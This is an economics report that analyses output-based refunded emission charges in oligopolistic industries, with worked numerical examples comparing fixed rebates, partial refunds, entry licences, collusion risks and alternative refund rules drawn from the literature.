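Emissions are 22% higher with the refund than with the fixed rebate. Of the extra 77.2 units, 57.6 come from dirtier production and 19.6 from higher output. Firms produce more because they spend less on abatement, 4.5 per unit of output instead of 8, and not because the refund is a more generous subsidy. In both cases each firm gets back exactly what it pays.

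The gap between the two policies depends heavily on the number of firms:

| Equal firms | Effective charge under the refund | Emissions, fixed rebate | Emissions, refunded charge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 216 | 400 | 85% |
| 2 | 2 | 288 | 416 | 44% |
| 4 | 3 | 346 | 423 | 22% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 393 | 428 | 9% |
| 200 | 3.98 | 430 | 432 | 0.4% |

Total emissions under the refunded charge hardly change from row to row. With fewer firms, the industry produces less but emits more per unit, and in this example the two effects nearly offset each other. A regulator who looked only at total emissions could therefore miss the share effect.

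The extra output may be a good thing, because a Cournot industry produces too little to begin with. The best charge and the best share of revenue to refund therefore both depend on how much market power the firms have.

### Two firms with different costs

Fischer proves several results about firms that differ, using a duopoly (an industry with two firms). Both have the same abatement costs, but one has higher production costs. The benchmark is again a charge with a fixed rebate that breaks even.

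To put numbers on the results, suppose that the two firms face the demand curve and abatement costs of the worked example, but that a unit costs one of them 30 to make before abatement and the other 20. The table compares a fixed rebate at a charge of 4 with two refunded charges, one at the same rate and one that reaches the same average intensity:

| Policy | Intensity, high-cost firm | Intensity, low-cost firm | Average intensity | Output | Emissions |
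| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge of 4, fixed rebate | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 44.7 | 268 |
| Charge of 4, refunded | 7.59 | 8.41 | 8.08 | 48.8 | 395 |
| Charge of 8.39, refunded | 4.91 | 6.71 | 6.00 | 44.9 | 270 |

Fischer shows that, at the same charge, the refund lowers each firm's full marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, including abatement and the net charge. In the example, where the charge is 4, this cost falls from 38 to 31.7 for the high-cost firm and from 28 to 21.8 for the low-cost one. Total output in a Cournot duopoly with linear demand depends only on the sum of the two marginal costs, so output rises. Intensity also rises, and emissions go up by 47%.

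The low-cost firm produces about 60% of the output, so it has a weaker incentive to abate. It becomes the dirtier of the two and pays its smaller rival a net 38 through the scheme, even though both firms could have abated at the same cost.

A regulator can reach the same emission intensity as under the fixed rebate by raising the charge. If the firms were identical, doubling the charge to 8 would produce exactly the same outcome as the fixed rebate. When production costs differ, no refunded charge can reproduce that outcome. Fischer proves that at the same average intensity, a refunded charge still leads to higher output and total emissions.

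In the proof, each firm could have chosen the average intensity, and if both had done so, their marginal costs would have been the same as under the fixed rebate. Each instead picks the intensity that is cheapest for itself given its own effective charge, so the sum of the two marginal costs, including net charges, is lower than under the fixed rebate.

In the example, this effect raises output and emissions by only 0.6% compared with the fixed rebate. To bring total emissions down to 268, the regulator would have to aim for a slightly lower average intensity. Abatement also costs 8.39 per unit of output instead of the necessary 8, because the small firm does too much of it. These losses are modest compared with the 47% increase in emissions at an unchanged charge, but avoiding that increase requires more than doubling the charge.

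The effect on total costs, which include production as well as abatement, is less obvious. If the refund shifted output to the low-cost firm, savings on production could offset the wasted abatement. The 2003 paper describes higher total costs only as possible. In the version published in 2011, Fischer concludes that total costs are higher for the same average intensity. The example is consistent with that conclusion. The high-cost firm's share of output rises slightly, from 38.8% to 39.3%, and the average cost of making a unit rises from 31.9 to 32.3.

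One of the 2003 results, that the refund widens the gap between the two firms' marginal costs for a given average intensity, does not seem to hold in general. In the example, the gap narrows from 10 to about 9.65, although the cost function satisfies all the paper's conditions. The summary of the 2011 version mentions only that production shifts among the participants and gives no direction. Which of two unequal firms gains from a refund probably depends on the details of their costs.

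### Choosing intensity before output

So far each firm has chosen its intensity and its output at the same time. But a power company may install a new burner years before it decides how much electricity to generate. Fischer also analyzes a two-stage game in which both firms choose their intensities, observe each other's choice and then decide how much to produce. Each firm must now consider how its intensity will affect its rival's output, because every extra unit the rival sells lowers the price.

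With a fixed rebate, the order makes no difference. A firm competes best when its marginal cost, including the charge, is as low as possible. It minimizes that cost by abating until the marginal cost of abatement equals *t*, as it would have done anyway.

With a refunded charge, the order does matter. Take two identical firms that have both abated up to the one-stage level of *t*/2, and suppose that firm 1 lets its intensity rise slightly. For each unit by which the intensity rises:

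- Firm 1 saves *t*/2 on abatement. It is now dirtier than average by half a unit, so the net charge on its extra output rises by *t* × ½ × ½ = *t*/4. Its marginal cost falls by *t*/4.
- Firm 2 is now cleaner than average by half a unit, so it receives a net payment of *t*/4 on its extra output. Its marginal cost also falls by *t*/4.

When demand has a slope of one, as in the worked example, a duopolist's output rises by two-thirds of any fall in its own marginal cost and drops by one-third of any fall in its rival's. Firm 2 therefore produces *t*/12 more, which on its own lowers the price by *t*/12. Firm 1's output changes too, but it was already producing its profit-maximizing amount, so a small change barely affects its profit. By becoming dirtier, firm 1 has increased the refund that firm 2 earns by expanding, so firm 1 has a reason to stay cleaner than it would in the one-stage game.

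To find where firm 1 stops, write *m* for its marginal abatement cost. The same reasoning at any level of *m* shows that firm 2's output rises by (3*t*/4 − *m*)/3 for each unit by which firm 1's intensity rises. That extra output costs firm 1 the same amount on the price of each unit it sells. Firm 1 is content when what it saves on abatement equals the effective charge plus this loss:

***m* = *t*/2 + (3*t*/4 − *m*)/3, which gives *m* = (9/16) × *t***

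The steepness of the demand curve does not affect the result. At a charge of 4, each firm abates until its marginal cost is 2.25 instead of 2, and the intensity is 7.75 instead of 8. With a fixed rebate the intensity would be 6, so the two-stage game restores only an eighth of the lost incentive.

For four identical firms, the same calculation gives 105/128 of the charge, or about 82%, compared with 75% in the one-stage game. In the worked example, this lowers the intensity from 7 to 6.72 and emissions from 423 to 401, still well above the 346 under a fixed rebate.

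When the firms differ, the algebra is messy and Fischer expects ambiguous results. In a duopoly, a firm with more than a third of the output will probably abate more than it would in the one-stage game, and a firm with less than a third may abate less. The smaller firm would still be cleaner, but by a smaller margin. According to the 2011 version, the main comparison holds in both games: at the same average intensity, the refunded charge leads to higher output, emissions and costs than the fixed rebate.

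### How much depends on the assumptions

The effective charge formula requires only that a firm takes the charge and the other firms' output and emissions as given. The results for output and total emissions also require Cournot competition, linear demand and a fixed number of firms.

Fischer defends using Cournot competition to model companies that set prices, on the grounds that refunding by output only works for products similar enough to add up, and that producers of such goods often compete through capacity, as electricity generators do. In support of this view, Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* shows that, under mild assumptions about demand, firms that first decide how much to produce and then compete on price end up at the Cournot outcome.

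The results are harder to apply to cars, which differ from one another and whose makers compete more directly on price. Fischer expects many of the results to hold because there too a firm with lower marginal costs charges less and sells more, but does not analyze this case in the 2003 paper, and prices and welfare would differ. The assumption of linear demand seems less likely to affect the direction of the results, though the exact percentages in the examples depend on it.

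The fixed number of firms is the more serious limitation. Heimvik notes that a refund could attract too many firms into a market. New entrants would reduce each existing firm's share of the pool, which would weaken the share effect. In the worked example, a fifth equal firm would raise the effective charge from 3 to 3.2, and it would take twenty firms to reach 3.8. An industry that has only four firms because entry is very expensive is unlikely to grow to twenty.

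## When market power makes an output subsidy useful

Market power and pollution distort output in opposite directions. In the worked example, four equal Cournot firms make 64 units when there is no policy, while a competitive industry would make 80. Suppose no firm can lower its emission intensity from 10. Each unit then costs society 60, with 20 from production and 40 from harm, so the best output is 40. An untaxed monopolist would also choose 40 to maximize its profit.

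### Buchanan's objection to a full tax

The American economist James Buchanan drew the lesson in a four-page article of 1969, *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*. A tax equal to the harm is right if firms are too small to affect the price. A firm with market power already holds output back, and the tax may push it down too far. In the example, a tax of 4 halves the monopolist's output and lowers welfare, which now includes the firms' profits, from 800 to 600:

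| Equal firms, no abatement possible | Output, no tax | Welfare, no tax | Output, tax of 4 | Welfare, tax of 4 | Best tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 800 | 20 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 711 | 26.7 | 711 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 512 | 32 | 768 | 3 |
| Very many | 80 | 0 | 40 | 800 | 4 |

With two firms, the full tax swaps too much output for too little and gains nothing. With four it helps, but a tax of 3 would help more. The last column follows a formula that economists derived for monopolies around 1980 and later extended to several firms. Ino and Matsumura (2025), in *The optimal fuel and emission tax combination for life-cycle emissions*, restate it. If emissions are proportional to output, it becomes

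**best tax = harm per unit of emissions − price ÷ (number of firms × elasticity of demand × intensity)**

The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The less they react, the more each firm gains by holding back output, and the lower the tax should be.

The oil market is a large example of restricted output limiting pollution. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2025) estimate that OPEC's market power reduced emissions by more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1970 and 2021. They value the effect on the climate at about $4.1 trillion.

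Buchanan's objection is weaker once firms can abate. With the abatement costs of the worked example, a plain tax of 4 raises welfare even under monopoly, from 800 to 864, because the gain from cleaner production exceeds the loss from lower output. With four firms, the same tax leads to the right intensity of 6 but only 38.4 units of output instead of 48, so welfare is 1,106 instead of the possible 1,152. The best the regulator can do with a tax alone is to lower it to about 3.3, which raises output but reduces abatement, and welfare reaches only about 1,123.

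### Refunding part of the charge

A regulator that refunds some of the revenue chooses both the charge and the share it gives back, so it can aim at the right intensity and the right output together. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, find that refunding by market share is harmful under perfect competition, as in the many-firm example. They also find that when identical firms compete imperfectly, a charge and refund can reach the best possible outcome without outside money, provided the marginal damage from pollution exceeds the marginal distortion from market power.

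To find the right scheme in the worked example, write *r* for the share of revenue refunded and *n* for the number of equal firms. Each firm gets back *r*/*n* of any extra charge it pays. For an intensity of 6 the effective charge must be 4, so

***t* × (1 − *r*/*n*) = 4**

At the best outcome each firm sells 48/*n* units. If it made one more, the price would fall by 1 on all of them, so it would lose 48/*n*. A payment of the same size for each extra unit removes the reason to hold back:

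***r* × *t* × 6 × (1 − 1/*n*) = 48/*n***

With four firms, the payment has to be 12. The second equation gives *r* × *t* = 2.67, and the first then gives a charge of 4.67, of which the regulator refunds 57%. For other numbers of firms:

| Equal firms | Charge | Share refunded | Net payment to the government per unit of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.00 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 75% | 8 |
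| 4 | 4.67 | 57% | 12 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 22% | 19.2 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 1% | 23.8 |

Every row has an intensity of 6, an output of 48 and a welfare of 1,152. As the number of firms grows, the refund shrinks toward zero and the charge falls toward the plain tax of 4. The charge is highest with two firms because the share effect is largest there. Without a refund, the best tax instead rises with the number of firms.

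Gersbach and Requate's condition is essentially that the emission charge raises enough money to fund the refund. At the best outcome, the price is 52 and a unit costs 28 to make, which leaves 24, the same as the harm from its emissions. With four Cournot firms, each sells 12 units and needs a margin of 12 on each, so the government can keep the other 12. With two firms, each sells 24 units and needs a margin of 24, so the government keeps nothing. If they needed more than 24, the government would have to add its own money.

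Suppose a unit of emissions did harm worth 2 instead of 4. The best intensity would be 8 and the best output 62. Two firms would each need a margin of 31, but the harm per unit of output would be only 16, so the scheme would need 15 per unit from outside. Four firms would each need a margin of 15.5, which a refund of 98% would just cover.

The condition is also harder to meet as an industry becomes cleaner. If new technology brought the best intensity down to 2 while a unit still cost 28 to make, the harm per unit would be 8 and four firms would need a margin of 16. Firms may also care less about a refund by then. *Profit-enhancing emissions taxes in near-zero-emissions industries* (Hirose, Ishihara and Matsumura, 2025) finds that, except under monopoly, a slightly higher tax raises firms' profits when emissions are close to zero, so firms might not resist it.

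For a monopolist, the refund is useless at any charge rate. A charge of 4 with a fixed rebate of 48 per unit of output would work, but it would cost the government a net 24 per unit. With several firms, a fixed rebate can have the same effect as the refund. Four firms that pay a charge of 4 and receive a fixed rebate of 12 per unit also choose an intensity of 6 and an output of 48.

### Why a full refund usually overshoots

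The correction for market power should shrink as firms are added, but a full refund cancels the whole charge however many firms there are.

Suppose that the regulator refunds everything and sets the charge at 5.33, so that four firms face an effective charge of 4. They choose the right intensity, 6. But each extra unit of output then earns them 24, twice what is needed to bring output to the right level of 48, so they make 57.6 units. Three firms would make 54 and ten would make 65.5. A full refund leads to the right output only when there are two firms.

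With four firms, the full refund and a plain tax of 4 both give welfare of 1,106. Output is 9.6 units too high under the full refund and 9.6 units too low under the plain tax. The full refund is better with two or three firms, and the plain tax is better with five or more. When each policy is fine-tuned for four firms, the plain tax does slightly better, with welfare of 1,123 against 1,114.

These differences are small, and a regulator might accept them to get a scheme that industry will tolerate. The ideal refund for four firms would leave them paying a net 576, so refunding would lose much of its political appeal.

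### Unequal firms

Gersbach and Requate's result applies to identical firms. If one firm has higher production costs than its rival, an output subsidy increases production at both, including the higher-cost firm, which ought to produce less.

In the duopoly where one firm's unit cost before abatement is 30 and the other's is 20, the best outcome is for the low-cost firm to make all 48 units. Under a plain tax of 4, the high-cost firm makes 9.3 units. A charge of 8 with a full refund, which would achieve the best outcome if both firms had the low cost, raises the high-cost firm's output to 17.9 units. Before abatement, each of those units costs 10 more than it would at the rival's plant. Welfare still rises from 872 to 954 because total output under the tax was so low. If the cost gap is 20 instead of 10, the refund lowers welfare from 842 to 825.

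The policy can therefore be harmful even in a duopoly, where the case for it looks best. Fischer cites earlier work in which emission policy is used to shift production between low-cost and high-cost firms. In other models Fischer cites, the best tax is nonlinear, is a percentage of the price, or depends on how much firms' costs vary. A refund paid at the same rate to every firm cannot favor the more efficient producer.

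### What the regulator has to know

To set the refund, the regulator needs to know how strongly buyers would respond to prices at an output it may never have observed. Suppose demand in the four-firm example is instead *P* = 180 − 2*Q*, which is twice as steep but still gives a competitive output of 80 at a price of 20. The best output is then 64, and each firm needs a payment of 32 per extra unit rather than 12. The ideal scheme would refund 123% of the revenue. A regulator that used the old charge of 4.67 and the old refund of 57% would get only 56 units.

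The number of firms is not a very good measure of competition either. Hirose and Matsumura (2025), in *Carbon-neutral emissions taxes in oligopolistic industries and competition structure*, revised in May 2026, study the tax that would bring an industry's emissions to net zero. In a standard model, this tax falls as the number of firms rises, but when they hold the industry's cost efficiency constant, it rises with the number of firms. They conclude that stronger competition calls for a higher tax, and that the number of firms may mislead unless one adjusts for differences in cost efficiency. They do not test refunds, but the warning applies to any rule that bases the refund on the number of firms in the pool.

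The four firms in the example might also compete harder than Cournot firms do, for instance by cutting prices. If so, their margins would be smaller, and a refund of 57% would be too large. A regulator could try to estimate the distortion from the gap between price and marginal cost, but it would need to know the firms' true costs, which they would have reason to overstate.

### Investment before production

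The right charge changes if firms choose their equipment before their output. In Fischer's two-stage duopoly, marginal abatement cost is nine-sixteenths of a fully refunded charge instead of half. At a charge of 8, marginal abatement cost is therefore 4.5 instead of 4, and emission intensity is 5.5 instead of 6. If the equipment permanently fixes the intensity, the regulator can restore it to 6 by lowering the charge to 7.11.

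That may not be enough if firms can also abate later, for example by buying cleaner fuel. The right charge for the fuel decision may not suit the investment decision. Gersbach and Requate conclude that in this case the refund can achieve the best outcome if it depends on each firm's share of investment as well as its market share. An earlier version, *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000), assumes that regulators cannot tie refunds to investment and finds that a refund based on market share is then only second best. It also argues that a refund rule meant to apply universally must pay firms in strict proportion to their market shares.

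A tax equal to the harm does not necessarily lead to the right investment either. Hirose and Matsumura (2024), in *Optimal Energy-Saving Investments and Jevons Paradox in Duopoly Markets*, model two firms that each choose whether to make an energy-saving investment before they compete in quantities. Under such a tax, a firm has too little incentive to invest when its rival does not. In Fischer's game, by contrast, investing first leads to more abatement. Whether firms invest too little or too much therefore depends on the policy and on how the investment works, so it is hard to recommend a simple correction.

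### Entry

A refund raises profits, and profits attract new firms. Suppose setting up a firm in the worked example costs 90. Under a plain tax of 4, four firms earn 92 each before that cost, and a fifth would reduce each firm's earnings to 64, so it stays out. With the ideal refund for four firms, each earns 144. A fifth firm now enters, and if the regulator adjusts the scheme to suit five firms, each of the five still earns 92.

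Total output is 48 either way, so buyers gain nothing from the fifth firm and society loses the 90 spent on setting it up. A license fee of 3 would keep it out. In principle, two firms would be enough, since a charge of 8 with a full refund also leads to an output of 48. But a regulator might hesitate to protect a duopoly based on its own estimates.

Cato (2010) finds in *Emission Taxes and Optimal Refunding Schemes with Endogenous Market Structure* that the refund draws in too many firms unless the government also taxes entry. An emission tax, a refund and an entry license together always achieve the best outcome, and the government breaks even.

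The license also helps where Gersbach and Requate's condition fails. In the case with harm of 2 and two firms, the scheme was short by 15 on each of 62 units, or 930 in all. Each firm earned 961, so the government could cover the gap by charging each 465 for a license, as long as setting up a firm cost less than 496.

### Correcting the price in other ways

A government that wants to keep a full refund can also tax sales. Yu (2012), in *An Optimal Ad Valorem Tax/Subsidy with an Output-Based Refunded Emission Payment*, combines the refund with a tax or subsidy set as a percentage of the price, for an oligopoly whose firms buy emission permits at auction.

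In the worked example, four firms under a full refund and an ordinary charge of 5.33 make 57.6 units, and adding a sales tax of 30% of the price brings them back to 48. The right tax rate is zero with two firms, and the tax becomes a subsidy of 40% with four firms and the steeper demand curve. The sales tax lets the regulator advertise that all the emission revenue goes back to industry, but setting it takes the same information about demand as a partial refund, and firms will probably notice the new tax.

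Another solution is to charge firms only for emissions above a target per unit of output. Ino and Matsumura cite their earlier finding that such a policy can reach the best outcome under imperfect competition, with the price of emissions equal to the harm. For the four firms in the example, the price would be 4 and the target 3. A firm with an intensity of 6 would then pay 12 per unit of output, because it would be charged for only half of its emissions. As with a fixed rebate, there is no share effect.

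Ino and Matsumura's 2025 paper uses two taxes instead of a subsidy, in a model of products such as cars that cause emissions both in production and in use. A low emission tax keeps manufacturers from cutting output too far, and an additional fuel tax makes drivers face the full harm. In their simulation with three manufacturers, the emission tax stays positive if production accounts for more than about 12% of life-cycle emissions. They cite estimates of 15 to 19% for cars with combustion engines and 58% for battery cars, so the condition looks realistic. But their model assumes that a factory's emissions depend only on how many cars it makes. If manufacturers could also clean up their factories, the low emission tax would give them too little reason to do so, a problem that a higher charge with a partial refund solves.

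## Investment, collusion and refund rules that restore the incentive

The analysis so far assumes that each firm moves along a smooth cost curve and treats the policy as settled. Large firms can also delay buying cleaner equipment, hold out for weaker rules, or agree with one another not to abate. All three affect which refund rule is best for a small pool.

### Buying cleaner equipment

A refund both strengthens and weakens a firm's incentive to buy clean technology. It keeps output high, so the equipment cleans up more units. But a firm with a large share of the refund pool loses part of the saving when its refund shrinks.

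Coria and Mohlin (2017), in *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion*, compare how fast a clean technology spreads under a plain emission tax and under a charge refunded in proportion to output. They find that refunding can speed up adoption if firms take the refund as given, but may speed it up or slow it down if firms account for their own influence on the refund.

The worked example shows why. Suppose that all firms have an intensity of 6, that a unit costs 28 to make, and that the charge is 4. One firm can buy a device that lowers its intensity by 0.1. With everyone's output unchanged, the device saves the firm:

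| Equal firms | Plain tax | Refund taken as given | Refund, allowing for the share effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.40 | 9.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 5.76 | 4.32 |

The refund encourages adoption with four firms, because the higher output outweighs the share effect, but discourages it with two. Rivals' reactions would change the amounts but not this ranking.

Coria and Mohlin also find that the effects of refunding fade as an industry gets cleaner, so it is unclear whether refunding keeps encouraging upgrades. In the example, suppose all four firms reach an intensity of 1 while a unit still costs 28 to make. The refund is then only 4 per unit, and output is 6% higher than under the plain tax. But each firm still gets back a quarter of any extra charge it pays. Another device of the same kind would save 5.44 under the plain tax and 4.32 under the refund, so the refund, which helped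 adoption before, now hinders it.

A chapter of the 2013 thesis *Essays on Environmental Taxation and Climate Policy* finds some indication that market power in the Swedish heat and power industry reduced investment in equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion. The share effect is probably not the main reason, since Fischer puts the largest pool share in Sweden at about 2%.

### Holding out for weaker rules

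A firm may also refuse to invest because it expects the government to back down. After American companies warned that emission standards under the 1970 Clean Air Act would force factories to close, Congress weakened and postponed the standards in 1977. In *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005) give this example and propose a remedy for industries with two firms.

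In their model, each firm can eliminate its emissions by paying a fixed sum for equipment. The government can commit to a type of policy, but it sets the rate after seeing which firms have invested. It cannot fine a firm for failing to invest, because a court could not verify the investment.

In the worked example, suppose that each firm emits 10 units per unit of output unless it buys equipment for 200, and that each unit of emissions does harm worth 1. The two Cournot firms already produce too little, so a government that can only tax emissions would set the tax at zero, whether one firm or neither had invested. Both firms know this, so neither invests, although equipping both would cost 400 and prevent harm worth 533.

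Breitscheidel and Gersbach suggest making a polluting firm pay a subsidy to a rival that has invested. The government announces a subsidy per unit of the clean firm's output and sends the polluter the bill. A higher subsidy leads the clean firm to expand, which raises total output and lowers emissions, so the government wants to raise it until the polluter has no profit left. In the example it reaches 13.7 per unit. After paying for any equipment, the firms earn:

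| Who invests | Investing firm | Other firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 511 | 511 |
| One | 1,080 | 0 |
| Neither | 711 | 711 |

Each firm does better by investing, whatever the other does. Both therefore invest, and no money changes hands.

Announcing a tax rate on the polluter works less well. The polluter would respond by producing less, and a tax high enough to eliminate its profit would drive it out of the market and leave a monopoly. In the example, the government would rather set the tax at zero, so neither firm invests. Breitscheidel and Gersbach prove that when each unit of emissions does the same harm, announcing the subsidy always solves the problem. The results also hold for equipment that reduces emissions without eliminating them, as long as it cuts them by more than half.

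The ranking reverses if the firms sell identical products and compete on price. No such scheme can make both firms invest, because competition would then push the price down to the cost of production and neither could recover the 200. An announced subsidy gets neither firm to invest, since the polluter never has any profit to pay it from, but an announced tax can get one to invest. At a tax of 10, both firms would charge 30 and sell 35 units each. The clean firm would earn 350 from its sales and another 350 from the tax on its rival, or 500 after paying for the equipment. Undercutting the rival would gain it nothing, because it would lose the tax money.

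This scheme avoids the share effect because a polluter gets none of its own money back, but a practical design may return some of it. For cars, Breitscheidel and Gersbach suggest taxing manufacturers on each dirty car and dividing the revenue in proportion to the clean cars each one sells. A company that sold both kinds and had 30% of the clean market would get back 30% of the tax on its own dirty cars.

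The scheme also depends on the two firms deciding separately whether to invest. Both would earn more if neither did, and firms that compete year after year may find a way to coordinate on not investing.

### Agreeing not to abate

Because the net payments in a refund pool always add up to zero, the charge drops out of the firms' joint profit:

**joint profit = *P* × *Q* − total production cost**

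If the firms acted as one, they would choose the intensity that makes production cheapest, which is 10 in the worked example. They would do so at any charge, as would a single firm alone in its pool.

The firms could collude on abatement without fixing prices. Suppose four equal firms face a refunded charge of 4 and agree to stop abating, but still compete on output. Each saves 4.5 per unit of output. Total output rises from 60.4 to 64, the price falls from 39.6 to 36, and each firm's profit rises from 228 to 256. Emissions rise from 423 to 640. Customers benefit from the lower price, so unlike an ordinary cartel's customers, they have no reason to complain.

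One firm could still cheat by abating while the others kept to the agreement. It would earn about 73 more until they noticed. If the agreement then collapsed, the firm would lose 28 in every later period, so cheating pays only if the interest rate is above about 38% per period. The others would probably notice soon, because if one of the four firms lowered its intensity from 10 to 7, everyone's refund per unit would drop from 40 to about 37.

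Differences in size do not necessarily prevent such an agreement. In the earlier pool with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, all four firms would gain from it if output stayed the same. The largest would save 4.48 per unit of output and the smallest 3.28, after allowing for the net payments the smallest receives for being cleanest.

Companies have colluded over pollution controls, though under an emission standard. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had coordinated to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The cleaning system uses a fluid, and the companies agreed to keep the fluid tanks small, which left more trunk space. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers cars whose tanks held 16 liters on average, about 13 liters less than they needed to comply. Car buyers and manufacturers gained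 from the collusion, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution left society €0.73 billion to €2.51 billion worse off.

They also prove that firms gain from jointly reducing abatement only if a firm's expected penalty is lower when other firms abate less. Under an emission standard, this may happen because a regulator hesitates to punish a whole industry, or because a clean competitor might report a dirty one. A refunded charge always creates this dependence, since every firm's refund rises when the others emit more.

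Competition law can help by making such agreements risky. The carmakers' meetings and emails left evidence. But firms in a small pool might settle on low abatement without discussing it, which would be much harder to prosecute.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several remedies applied to the four equal firms. The last column shows what happens if the firms agree on their intensity but still compete on output.

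| Scheme | Charge | Intensity, firms acting separately | Output | Revenue kept by government | Intensity, firms colluding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunded charge | 4 | 7 | 60.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Higher refunded charge | 5.33 | 6 | 57.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed rebate of 24 | 4 | 6 | 57.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial refund of 57% | 4.67 | 6 | 48 | 576 | 8 |
| Wider pool | 4 | 6.1 | 57.9 | 0 | 6.4 |
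| Refund based on the others' intensity | 4 | 6 | 57.6 | 0 | 10 |

For the wider pool, the table assumes that the four firms together make 10% of the pool's output and that the other members have the same average intensity.

Raising the charge is the simplest remedy, but a single rate corrects the share effect exactly only if all pool shares are equal. The regulator could instead give each firm its own rate, equal to the desired charge divided by one minus its pool share. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, rates of 6.67, 5.71, 5 and 4.44 would give every firm the desired effective charge of 4. But the largest firm would pay 50% more per unit of emissions than the smallest, which it would surely contest. If the rates followed current shares, firms would also have a reason to stay small. Higher charges also make collusion more attractive. At a charge of 5.33, an agreement not to abate would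 be worth 49 to each firm, compared with 28 at a charge of 4.

A fixed rebate is the only remedy in the table that restores the whole incentive and preserves it when the firms collude. It therefore looks like the best choice for a small pool, provided the rebate really is fixed. Fischer warns that, over time, it may not seem fixed to firms that know the government wants the scheme to break even.

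Suppose the regulator sets each year's rebate to pay out the previous year's revenue. A firm that cuts its emissions by one unit saves 4 in charges now, but next year's refunds fall by 4 in total, and its own refund falls by 1. At an interest rate of 5%, its effective charge is 3.05, barely more than the 3 it would face with an ordinary refund. If the four firms colluded, their joint effective charge would be only 0.19. To avoid this, the regulator has to base the rebate on something the firms cannot influence, such as engineering estimates, and accept that the scheme may run a surplus or a deficit.

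The partial refund partly protects against collusion because the government keeps some of the revenue. The firms as a group still pay 43% of the charge, or 2 per unit of emissions, so they would jointly choose an intensity of 8. The drawback is still the net bill of 576.

A wider pool weakens both the share effect and collusion, but it requires a common measure of output and may produce large transfers between industries. If the four firms had an intensity of 6 and the other members averaged 2, the pool's average would be 2.4, and each of the four would pay a net 14.4 per unit of output. Fischer adds that the subsidy is unlikely to suit every industry in the pool equally well, because demand and outside competition differ between them. Widening the pool is therefore most useful where industries already have something in common, as the users of large boilers do in Sweden.

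### A three-part policy

Bontems (2018), in *Refunding Emissions Taxes*, tries to remove the output subsidy while keeping the refund. In this scheme, the government sets a charge on emissions, a payment per unit of output and a payment toward abatement spending. Either payment can be negative, making it a tax. Bontems shows that, for identical firms that take prices as given, the right combination usually leads to the same output and emissions as a plain tax while returning some or all of the revenue.

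In one of Bontems's examples, a firm sells at a fixed price *p*, producing *q* units costs *q*²/2, and reducing emissions to *e* costs (*q* − *e*)²/2. If the price is 20 and the firm pays a tax of 8 per unit of emissions with no refund, it makes 12 units, emits 4, spends 32 on abatement and pays 32 in tax. To return the whole 32 without changing the firm's choices, the government doubles the emission charge to 16, pays the firm 8 per unit of output and taxes its abatement spending at 100%. The government then collects 64 from the charge and 32 from the abatement tax, which together equal the 96 it pays the firm for output.

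Without the tax on abatement, the doubled charge would lead firms to abate too much. With other cost functions the signs reverse, so the charge is lower than the plain tax, abatement is subsidized and output is taxed.

The method does not work in this report's main worked example, where doubling both output and emissions doubles abatement spending. In this case, which Bontems excludes, any combination of the three rates that matches the plain tax leaves the government with the same revenue as that tax, so there is nothing to refund.

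It is also unclear how well the policy would suit a small pool. Bontems leaves imperfect competition to future research. The three rates would avoid the share effect if the government set them in advance, but if it kept adjusting them to balance the budget, each firm would again affect its own refund. Firms with different costs would each need their own output rate. With uniform rates, the version of Bontems's example that benefits industry shifts production and emissions toward the larger firms. Like Norway's fund, the policy depends on reliable figures for abatement spending.

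### Refunds based on the other firms' intensity

A regulator can remove the share effect directly by leaving each firm out of the average that determines its refund. Write *μ̄*ₒ for the average intensity of the other firms, weighted by output. The firm then pays

**net payment = *t* × (*μ* − *μ̄*ₒ) × *q***

A firm that raises its emission intensity pays the full *t* on the extra emissions from each unit it makes, because *μ̄*ₒ does not change. It therefore abates until −*c*′(*μ*) = *t*, whatever its pool share. An extra unit of output adds *t* × (*μ* − *μ̄*ₒ) to its net payment, the same as under a fixed rebate of *t* × *μ̄*ₒ per unit.

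This rule solves a problem that a higher refunded charge could not. In the duopoly where one firm's production costs are 10 higher than the other's, at a charge of 4 both firms choose an intensity of 6, and the outcome is the same as under the fixed rebate.

The drawback is that the refunds may not add up to the revenue. Take three firms with outputs of 200, 100 and 100, intensities of 2, 4 and 6, and a charge of 1:

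| Firm | Output | Intensity | Charge paid | Others' average intensity | Refund | Net payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 2 | 400 | 5.00 | 1,000 | −600 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.33 | 333 | +67 |
| C | 100 | 6 | 600 | 2.67 | 267 | +333 |
| Pool | 400 | 3.5 (average) | 1,400 | | 1,600 | −200 |

The regulator collects 1,400 and pays out 1,600, so it has to find the other 200 elsewhere. Under an ordinary refund, A would receive a net 300, B would pay a net 50 and C a net 250. Leaving each firm out of its own average divides these amounts by one minus the firm's pool share. This doubles A's net receipt but raises B's and C's net payments by only a third.

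In general, the scheme runs a deficit if the large firms are cleaner than average and a surplus if they are dirtier. Swapping A's and C's intensities would produce a surplus of 200. The budget balances if all firms have the same output or the same intensity. Firms that differ in size but have the same abatement costs would all choose the same intensity, so the deficit might be small in practice.

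If the regulator covered the shortfall by cutting all refunds in proportion, the share effect would return, because each refund would again depend on total revenue, including the firm's own payment. The regulator could instead divide each firm's payment among the other firms in proportion to their output. A, B and C, which pay 400, 400 and 600, would then receive 667, 400 and 333, which adds up to the 1,400 collected. Each firm would still face the full charge on its own emissions.

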